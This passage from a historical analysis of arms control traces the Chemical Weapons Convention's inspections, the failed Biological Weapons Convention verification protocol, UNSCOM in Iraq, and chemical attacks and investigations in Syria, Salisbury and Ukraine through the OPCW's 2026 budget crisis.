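| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and have modest commercial uses | Declarations, and the closest inspection of ordinary industry |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene | Declarations and occasional inspections |
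| Other plants | Large producers of many unlisted organic chemicals | Declarations and occasional inspections |

A new party first declares what it has. According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, a state has 30 days to report any chemical weapons and production plants, along with its plans for destroying them. It must also report the relevant parts of its civilian industry, and it updates these figures every year. OPCW inspectors then visit the plants to compare the declarations with what they find.

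The treaty gives states with chemical weapons ten years from its entry into force to destroy them while inspectors watch. Negotiators had planned for states to destroy equal amounts each year. In February 1992 Russia told them it could not guarantee to meet the deadline, so they allowed a slow start, with 1 per cent due after three years and 45 per cent after seven. A state in difficulty could also ask the other parties for up to five more years. These concessions weakened a central promise of the treaty, but a strict deadline might have kept out Russia, which had the largest stockpile.

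Routine visits go only to sites that a state has declared. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, which any party can demand at any place on another party's territory, declared or not. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that negotiators first imagined these as "rather dramatic measures of last resort".

The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the BWC, by contrast, one permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation. The inspected state may learn the exact location only 12 hours before the team lands.

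The inspected state gets time to prepare and can limit what inspectors see. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to allow only a few hours' preparation, while one proposal would have allowed six months. According to von Wagner's note, the compromise was up to 48 hours in a normal case and 120 hours at most. The state can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, shut down computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

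Five days might be enough to move some evidence, though chemical residues are hard to remove completely. An inspection also requires a government to make an accusation, which has been harder to obtain. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection, or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use, since the treaty entered into force in 1997. States have turned to improvised missions instead. The inspectors' secretariat has no power to start an investigation itself, as OPCW (2025) reminded its members that October.

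The CWC also uses trade to press states to join. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with states that have not joined, and from April 2000 the same rule applied to Schedule 2. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to these states only with a guarantee of peaceful use. These restrictions made staying out costly for any country with a large chemical industry, a commercial pressure that the Geneva Protocol had lacked.

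### Ratification, and an attack in Tokyo

The CWC opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within two days. It would enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, but not before January 1995. Governments used the wait to set up the OPCW and write the inspectors' procedures.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. Negotiators had designed the CWC for governments and their armies, and its routine inspectors would probably have missed the sect's laboratory because nobody had declared it. The treaty applies to private groups indirectly, by requiring each party to make chemical weapons a crime for everyone on its territory. The OPCW still bases its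 counter-terrorism work on a 2001 decision that carrying out the whole treaty contributes to fighting terrorism (OPCW, 2026).

The effect of the Tokyo subway attack on ratification is hard to measure. Japan passed a law against chemical weapons within weeks and ratified the treaty in September 1995. Supporters elsewhere gained a vivid argument, but it did not persuade the US Senate to act quickly, and opponents could reply that a treaty between states would not have stopped a sect.

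President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, opposed it, and in September 1996 the administration called off a vote that it expected to lose. The conservative Heritage Foundation warned in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors might visit even farm businesses that used certain fertilisers or pesticides, and that companies would face heavy costs. In an earlier paper, *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, it recalled that the Soviet Union had signed the BWC and then violated it "with impunity".

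The Soviet example was the critics' best argument, since even a much better inspection system could miss a hidden programme. But American law already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so rejecting the treaty would have preserved little of the arsenal. Rejection would also have left the United States without a seat on the Executive Council and exposed its companies to the trade limits. The manufacturers' association, which supported ratification, estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales.

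Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the US Senate had voted. The Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds, and the United States ratified it the next day. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections that nobody could refuse, but the Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval, including one that barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

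According to ADST, an American diplomatic history association, 87 states were parties when the treaty entered into force. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, did not ratify until November.

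## 1991 to 2026: the failure to add inspections to the biological ban

While diplomats were finishing the chemical treaty, UN inspectors in Iraq were learning how hard it is to prove that a government has made biological weapons. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but had not ratified it when it lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and said that an oil embargo and other sanctions would stay in place until it did. The Council also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out inspections.

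For four years Iraq said that it had done only a little defensive research, with a staff of ten. UNSCOM doubted this, and in autumn 1994, according to FAS, it set out to account for all the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing microbes) that Iraq had acquired. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that inspectors found 22 tonnes of media unused and another 20 tonnes missing, which Iraq said its hospitals had used to diagnose patients. The inspectors rejected this explanation because hospitals had no use for those types of media in those amounts. They suspected a factory at Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the later war, records that after interviewing more than 50 Iraqis, UNSCOM decided that Iraq's declarations were "fundamentally wrong".

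On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied putting the agents into weapons. UNSCOM's report for that year, published in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), describes the weeks that followed. Iraq threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of August. On 7 August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government dropped its threat and claimed that Kamel had hidden the truth from everyone else. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with agents just before the war. It also said it had first decided to acquire biological weapons in 1974, two years after signing the BWC. Three days later the inspectors obtained a large cache of documents.

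Iraq first admitted the programme five weeks before Kamel defected, although he often gets the credit for exposing it. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". Import records forced Iraq to make that admission, and Kamel's defection then forced it to admit to the weapons as well. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, which made its figures very hard to check, and in 1999 UNSCOM still could not verify its biological declaration.

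No treaty body has had powers like UNSCOM's. By October 1995 it was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and had 22 cameras at three of the sites. Its biological team, based in Baghdad, had made more than 150 visits in six months, mostly without notice. CWC inspectors have to give notice even for a challenge inspection. UNSCOM also flew over Iraq and asked foreign governments what their companies had sold there. Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war and wanted to sell oil, but it still kept to its original false account for more than four years.

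### The scientists' list

Iraq and the Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the BWC needed inspections too. At the treaty's third review conference, in September 1991, the United States blocked negotiations, arguing that no international body could verify compliance. Kenneth Ward, later deputy head of the American delegation to the talks, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the compromise was to have a group of government experts study what was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts") and chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. At its first session it listed 21 possible measures.

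| | Type of measure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the site | Monitoring information | Following publications; following legislation; data on transfers and production; sharing information between states |
| | Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
| | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| | Inspection from outside | Sampling; observation; auditing |
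| At the site | Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by staff |

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was making weapons. The experts then examined five combinations, such as declarations checked by visual inspection. They found that some combinations would reveal more than the same measures used separately, but others could make the weaknesses worse. They most often cited declarations as useful to combine with other measures. The experts also heard about two trial inspections, one at a British pharmaceutical pilot plant and one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant. The governments involved reported that neither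 had exposed commercial secrets.

Ward calls the findings "vague and inconclusive". They were certainly cautious, but the experts' instructions did not allow them to propose a system.

### What the protocol would have required

President Clinton's administration also doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the BWC, but it thought that more openness might deter cheating. In September 1994 the parties agreed to negotiate a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would legally bind only the states that joined it. The negotiators worked by consensus, so their mandate had to offer something to every bloc. Western governments wanted measures to check compliance, Russia wanted definitions of the treaty's terms, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries, wanted more trade and scientific cooperation.

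The negotiators held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Revill, Borrie and Lennane, two of whom took part as diplomats, write in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) that the last version of the working draft still had more than 1,000 disputed passages in brackets. On 30 March 2001 Tóth, who chaired these talks as well, offered a compromise text of about 210 pages.

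Under Tóth's text, each state would have to declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, including some biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit a few declared sites, chosen at random, where they could not take samples and the host government would control what they saw. A clarification visit could follow if consultations failed to settle a question about a declaration, such as whether a state had left out a site. A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation of a particular facility, a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack. A new Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons would run the system.

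### The American objections

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the protocol text, even with changes. The State Department's International Information Programs published his speech in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001).

Mahley's main objection was that the CWC was the wrong model. Industry makes the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, which inspectors can recognise by their special equipment. An undeclared plant would be suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could serve a weapons programme, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection.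 Most visits would also be in the countries with the most biotechnology, which were the least likely to cheat.

Ward repeats Britain's old warning that a state could hide a weapons plant in a small space, and adds that it would not need a stockpile because it could take over legitimate plants when it wanted weapons. Biological sites are also quick to clean, so inspectors might find nothing even at a site that had been used for weapons work. Mahley said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even those would not produce accurate or complete information.

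The United States also thought it had the most to lose, because it had the largest declared biodefence programme and inspectors might learn where its protection was weak. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, names American reluctance to open this work to scrutiny as another reason for the rejection. Drug and biotechnology companies worried about trade secrets. Mahley pointed out that even a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market. Revill and colleagues quote a former UNSCOM official, Nikita Smidovich, who thought chemical companies had accepted the CWC partly out of "historical guilt" about their industry's past, but the biological industry felt no such guilt.

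Finally, critics feared that the draft would create false confidence. It exempted many sites from declaration, and Mahley warned that a state could cheat at a site it had lawfully left undeclared. Ward argues that a suspected state would present an inconclusive investigation as proof of innocence and demand that others sell it sensitive equipment. Mahley also worried that a false accusation might damage an innocent company's business before the company could refute it.

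### The case for the protocol

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, an American biologist who campaigned for the protocol, answered most of these points in *Allergic Reaction*, shortly before Mahley spoke. She argued that the protocol was designed to raise or settle suspicions so that intelligence agencies could concentrate on the right places, not to catch every cheat. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that greater openness could make cheating harder, even though the treaty would remain unverifiable by American standards.

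Rosenberg's argument about deterrence came from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A government that wants biological weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant, which has an ordinary reason to buy the equipment and employ specialists. If the government had to declare the plant and might receive visits, it would probably move the work to a secret site, where both are harder to explain. This fits the Soviet case well, because Biopreparat depended on a real pharmaceutical industry for its cover.

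The protocol's supporters also disputed Mahley's numbers. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, cited national surveys that found 30 to 50 sites to declare in Canada, about 40 in Italy, and about 50 across the five Nordic countries. Both counts may be right, because Mahley included every site that could be misused, while they included only those the draft focused on. The two sides disagreed about whether monitoring the sites most useful to a cheating state was worthwhile if it could use others instead. MacEachin argued that monitoring was meant to force cheats to use those other sites.

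Pearson and colleagues also thought the United States should have compared the protocol with having no protocol, since no inspection system gives complete information. Without it, governments would have only press reports, intelligence and patchy voluntary declarations. The protocol's mandatory declarations would give them statements to compare with other evidence, and a way to ask about the gaps. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2016) later made a similar point, that verification should increase governments' confidence without promising a yes-or-no answer on compliance.

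The CWC's example helped the supporters on secrecy. The United States had already accepted that treaty, which allows more intrusive inspections than the draft protocol did. The treaty also covers some of the same sites, because toxins fall under both bans. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the talks, and all concluded that visits could increase confidence while protecting confidential information. Rosenberg also accused American officials of complaining about weaknesses they had put into the text. They had insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites and on the ban on sampling, and in 2001 they opposed declaring any production plants except those making vaccines.

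Rosenberg was too optimistic about investigations. She thought a government could have demanded one after the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, forcing Moscow to refuse in public. But Britain and the United States avoided even the BWC's complaints procedure after a Soviet scientist told them about Biopreparat, and no CWC party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The protocol's supporters had a much stronger case for declarations. UNSCOM caught Iraq by comparing Iraq's declarations with what foreign companies had sold it. The protocol would also have produced declarations, but without the sanctions and surprise visits that gave UNSCOM its leverage. It would probably have caught few determined cheats directly, but it would still have been better than having no checks, because it would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

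### Would it have passed anyway?

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without American opposition. He says Russia was using its demand for definitions to protect illegal work. Russia proposed threshold quantities of agents, below which a state would count as obeying the treaty. That would have undermined the general purpose criterion, under which the legality of holding an agent depends on what it is for. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the BWC because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to drop investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and its delegation revived the story that bad meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

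Iran, China, India and Pakistan led a separate campaign against export controls. They wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, the suppliers' arrangement that began after Iraq's gas attacks. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states asked the negotiators to return to the old bracketed draft. Ward takes this request as the end of Tóth's compromise.

Other observers were more hopeful. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reports that the same session ended with applause. Pearson and colleagues count more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states as supporting the use of Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision in the days before Mahley spoke. Any one state could still have refused, so Ward may be right about the outcome. But because the United States rejected the text, Russia and Iran never had to choose between accepting it and taking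 the blame for its failure.

Some Americans who knew the treaty well wanted to accept the protocol. James Leonard, who had represented the United States at the Geneva talks in 1969, told Congress in July 2001 that even a clearly imperfect protocol would improve American security, according to International Information Programs.

Other governments considered continuing without the United States. NTI reports that Tóth saw little sense in a protocol that left out one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, but the attack did not change American policy on the protocol. At the review conference in November and December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year to prevent its collapse. *Biological Disarmament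 Diplomacy in The Doldrums* (Sims, 2003) records that when the conference resumed in 2002, the parties agreed only to hold three weeks of meetings a year until 2005. They never cancelled the mandate, but nobody has used it since.

### What the BWC has instead

The parties do have a system of declarations, but it is voluntary. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year about matters such as high-security laboratories and biodefence work, and in 1991 they widened the exchange. SIPRI found that by 1993 only 58 of more than 130 parties had ever taken part, and 12 had done so in all seven rounds.

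Participation has since improved. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites the treaty's 2025 annual report, which counted 113 submissions. The BWC now has nearly 190 parties, so about 40 per cent still filed nothing. Of the states that did file, 74 kept their reports from the public. No official body has the job of checking whether the reports are true.

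The treaty has no equivalent of the OPCW. Its Implementation Support Unit, created in 2007, had three staff in 2022, and the review conference at the end of that year agreed to add a fourth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the BWC's annual budget at about $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run.

### The talks since 2022

In December 2022, the same review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, science and technology, and international cooperation. Its members decide by consensus, as the negotiators of the 1990s did.

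Specialists disagree about what it should aim for. Revill and colleagues suggested a new VEREX to assess modern tools, such as microbial forensics and open-source data, because they thought a full protocol no longer suited political conditions. Dando and Whitby (2025) still favour mandatory declarations and visits modelled on the CWC's. The draft report before the working group in December 2025 was more modest than either proposal and recommended a further working group to discuss compliance and verification.

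Three months earlier, in September 2025, Donald Trump had made a more ambitious proposal. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the protocol talks, and some analysts hoped it would bring Washington back into them.

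According to the Georgetown article, such a system could translate and compare the yearly declarations, check them against scientific papers, patents and purchasing records, and flag changes for a human analyst. That would be a cheaper version of UNSCOM's audit in Iraq. But most declarations are restricted, so a system that used only public data would provide detailed information about the most open countries and little about secretive ones. It also could not make a government admit inspectors, and other states would want to know who controlled it. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial.

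The United States had released few details by early 2026, and the idea has had little visible effect on the negotiations. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an account of the working group's August session, lists seven subjects, and the idea is not among them. It was also not among the proposals reported from the December session. In August the delegates made progress on plans for a body to review new science, including how often it would report. Much as in 2001, they remained divided over export controls, with some states wanting easier access to biological technology and others defending their right to refuse sales. They had five negotiating days left to finish their report.

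Those days began on 7 December 2026. In a video message to the opening meeting, António Guterres warned that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to use. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, he said "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it" and urged delegates to reach consensus that week. Even if they reached it, their recommendations would still need approval from the next review conference in 2027, thirty-six years after the BWC's parties first asked experts how to check compliance with the treaty.

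## 1997 to 2026: the inspected treaty put to the test

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, at an army depot in Kentucky. Eight states had declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes since the CWC took effect, and inspectors have verified that all of it was destroyed. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of it. No other treaty has eliminated so large an arsenal of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

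The CWC gave states until April 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons, with a possible extension to April 2012. The two largest owners, the United States and Russia, missed both deadlines. By April 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia about 60 per cent. Russia finished in September 2017.

The delay had more to do with local opposition in the United States and a shortage of money in Russia than with cheating. The US Army planned to burn the weapons at the depots where it stored them, and people living nearby feared the smoke. Congress had forbidden the army to move the weapons across state lines, so it could not take them to a depot that already had an incinerator. Residents in Colorado and Kentucky persuaded Congress to look for another method, and the main plants there opened only in 2016 and 2019. Russia opened its first destruction plant in December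 2002 with German help, and American and European governments paid for part of its programme. Congress held up the American share for a time, partly because some members doubted that Russia had declared everything.

The treaty allowed no extension beyond 2012. In December 2011 its members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the states that were behind schedule keep destroying their weapons under closer reporting. They had little choice, since a penalty would not have sped up the destruction. Inspectors also knew how much remained and where, so the delay was much less dangerous than a hidden stock would have been.

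Japan is still recovering the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

Inspectors also visit civilian industry. In 2025 they made 200 inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at plants that make unlisted chemicals. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most are not inspected in a given year. The visits probably work mainly by making it risky to misuse a declared plant. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that 62 of the 193 parties still have no national laws to carry out the treaty, or only partial ones.

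### Syria joins under threat

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Syria had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1968 but had not joined the CWC. Under American and Russian pressure, it agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avert air strikes threatened by the United States (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). It joined the treaty on 14 September, and two weeks later the Security Council backed the disarmament plan.

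Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Because of the civil war, other governments shipped them abroad to destroy them, and the last load left in June 2014, ten months after the Ghouta attack. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared. The United States took 26 years to destroy its own stock, though that stock was about twenty times larger. Syria moved quickly because Washington was threatening to bomb it and Moscow, its main ally, wanted the deal.

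Chemical attacks in Syria continued while its declared chemicals were being removed from the country. Many of the attacks used chlorine, which is not on the treaty's schedules because it has so many ordinary uses, but is illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion. Government forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine killed people in Douma in April 2018. Flatoff (2026) notes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the United States answered both attacks with air strikes. FDD, a policy institute in Washington, cites reports of more than 300 chemical attacks by Bashar al-Assad's government.

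At first the OPCW's investigators could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. The CWC's members, none of whom has a veto, voted in June 2018 to give the OPCW its own team for identifying attackers in Syria.

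Assad's government never let that team into the country, so the team relied on samples, witnesses and records from elsewhere. By January 2026 it had issued five reports on seven attacks, blaming government forces for six and Islamic State for one. The fifth report covers an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016 that injured 35 people. The team found "reasonable grounds" to blame the Syrian air force, a lower standard than a criminal court would need to convict. Syria and Russia denied that the government had used chemical weapons at all.

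The penalties came slowly. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria did nothing. In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office, the first time it had punished a state this way. Losing these rights mattered little to Assad. Reports of chemical attacks had become much rarer by then, but his forces had also retaken most of the country, so it is hard to say how much credit the air strikes or the investigators deserve.

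### What Assad had hidden

Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. They compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and over the years they listed 26 gaps or contradictions, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. By the spring of 2026 they had resolved only seven.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, but more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these. Samples from buried barrels at one site contained chemical warfare agents. The new authorities also handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents.

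The largest find came that May, at several undeclared sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the teams located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to the Emirati radio station Hit 96.7. In June, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type that had struck Ghouta. The United Nations' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that France's delegate thought the find was "only just beginning to reveal the extent of the programme". Russia's delegate said the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly.

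Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. Former weapons experts had told OPCW inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them in December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

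Syria got its voting rights back on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision had required it to complete every outstanding measure first, and as of May it had completed none. In November 2025, members had agreed to let the Executive Council judge the country's progress instead. Qatar proposed the restoration, 66 other states co-sponsored it, and the council adopted it by consensus (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Restoring the rights was reasonable because the new government was helping to expose the old one's crimes, but it made the original condition look negotiable.

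In August, inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified there since 2014. The bombs belonged to the treaty's category for unfilled munitions and equipment (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). Syria had also reported another production plant and a newly found chemical used to make nerve agents. The government was holding 18 suspects, including senior military officials, and preparing the first court hearing.

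The inspectors could therefore tell that Syria was lying, and they reported for more than a decade that its declaration was incomplete, but they reached the hidden weapons only after the government fell. Similarly, the truth about Sverdlovsk came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. No CWC member demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected Syrian site. Inspectors would have needed safe passage through a civil war, and the government could still have refused them entry. Enforcement would then have been left to the Security Council, where Russia protected Assad.

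The first operation was still worth doing, because it removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons from a country where Islamic State was capturing military bases. The hidden weapons found so far are few by comparison, though nobody knows what remains. Katoub told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration even now.

### The poisonings and the list

In March 2018 somebody used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July after coming into contact with the same agent. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identification but did not say who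 had made the agent. Britain blamed officers of Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied any involvement.

The general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon, but the treaty's schedules listed none of these agents. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed their existence in 1992, the year negotiators finished the text. Members added them in November 2019, in the first change to the schedules. They adopted two proposals, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia. The change came 27 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure, but only 20 months after the attack in Salisbury.

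The new entries took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden concluded that someone had poisoned him with a Novichok, and the OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on senior Russian officials, but Russia again denied responsibility. In 2021 a group of 45 states put formal questions to Russia through the OPCW, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

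Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs, and concluded that it had killed him. Russia rejected the finding. Epibatidine is not on the schedules either, but Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, told the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The BWC may also cover epibatidine.

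These cases support the drafters' decision to ban weapons by purpose instead of by list. But a broad definition only settles whether an attack was illegal. Britain and its allies had to use their own police, intelligence services and sanctions to pursue the attackers, and could not get Russia to hand over any suspects.

### Allegations in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has repeatedly accused Russian troops of using tear gas and other chemicals. In May 2024 the United States said Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. The OPCW says allegations against both sides continue to grow.

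The OPCW sent teams to Ukraine three times at the government's request. In reports published between November 2024 and June 2025, they confirmed that grenades and soil samples contained the tear gas CS. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples along the front line, and the teams verified that the chain of custody was intact. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare, which settles for its members a question on which the United States and the General Assembly disagreed during the Vietnam War.

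The teams had no authority to say who had used the gas. The OPCW's standing mandate to identify attackers covers only Syria, and members would have to decide separately to extend it to Ukraine. Inspectors also do not routinely check how much tear gas a state holds. In July 2025 Russia asked for a visit of its own, but in March 2026 it was still discussing the terms with the OPCW.

Stricker (2025), an FDD analyst, suggested giving Russia the same 90-day ultimatum that Syria received, followed by suspension if it did not comply. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, so its opponents could in theory win such a vote. Suspending Russia would be much riskier than suspending Syria, because Russia could respond by shutting out inspectors or leaving the treaty. In November 2023 members imposed a smaller penalty by not giving Russia enough votes to keep its seat on the Executive Council.

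The OPCW also depends on its members to request action in Sudan's civil war. The United States accused the Sudanese army of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. Several African states asked Sudan for explanations through the Executive Council, but as of March 2026 the OPCW had received no request that it considered well enough supported to justify further action.

### Is use now rare and costly?

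Defenders of the treaty can reply that its failures stand out because chemical weapons have become unusual. In the 1980s Iraq used gas for years, and many other countries reportedly had chemical weapons. Now 193 states have accepted the ban and only four have not. Russia and Ukraine have fought Europe's largest war since 1945, yet there is no good public evidence that either has used nerve agents on the battlefield. Governments accused of using chemical weapons now deny it, whereas Germany in 1915 and Italy in the 1930s defended their use.

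Breaking the ban has also had consequences. Assad lost his declared arsenal, American missiles hit his bases twice, and some of his officials are now in custody.

That reply is fairly convincing about large armies but much less so about the people of Syria. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, writes that chemical weapons have killed thousands since 1993, despite the ban and a general view that they have little military use. That view also weakens the case for crediting the treaty. Assad stayed in power for eleven years after Ghouta. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (2026) describes the rule against use as firmly established in international law but inconsistently enforced.

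On balance, the inspections have helped. They gave governments enough confidence to destroy the weapons they had declared, and they gave victims in Syria a record of who attacked them. But they could not make Assad declare all his weapons, and inspectors cannot punish a state whose allies are strong enough to protect it. Even so, the inspected treaty has achieved more than the BWC, which has no inspectors.

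### Inspectors without money

The United States did more than any other country to put inspections into the CWC, and it is the largest contributor to the OPCW's budget. In October, Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Five days earlier, Stricker (2026) had pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself considered these agencies directly useful to American security.

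On 23 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid in full. Late payments had already emptied its reserve fund in October 2025, and that fund covers at most about five weeks of work. Members had also decided that voluntary donations, not the regular budget, should pay for most of the work in Syria.

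Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the organisation might have to suspend the destruction of weapons in Syria (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). Koblentz had warned in February 2026 that Assad's supporters were rearming while some of his chemical weapons were still missing (*Assad loyalists are regrouping*).

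## The lags and triggers compared

How long it took to control gas depends on which stage counts as control. Inspectors were still finding undeclared chemical weapons in Syria when the OPCW ran short of money in November 2026, 111 years after the gas attack at Ypres. The table below shows each lag as the difference between calendar years, except where months matter, and lists the new generations of weapon that appeared in each interval.

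| | From | To | Lag | New generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
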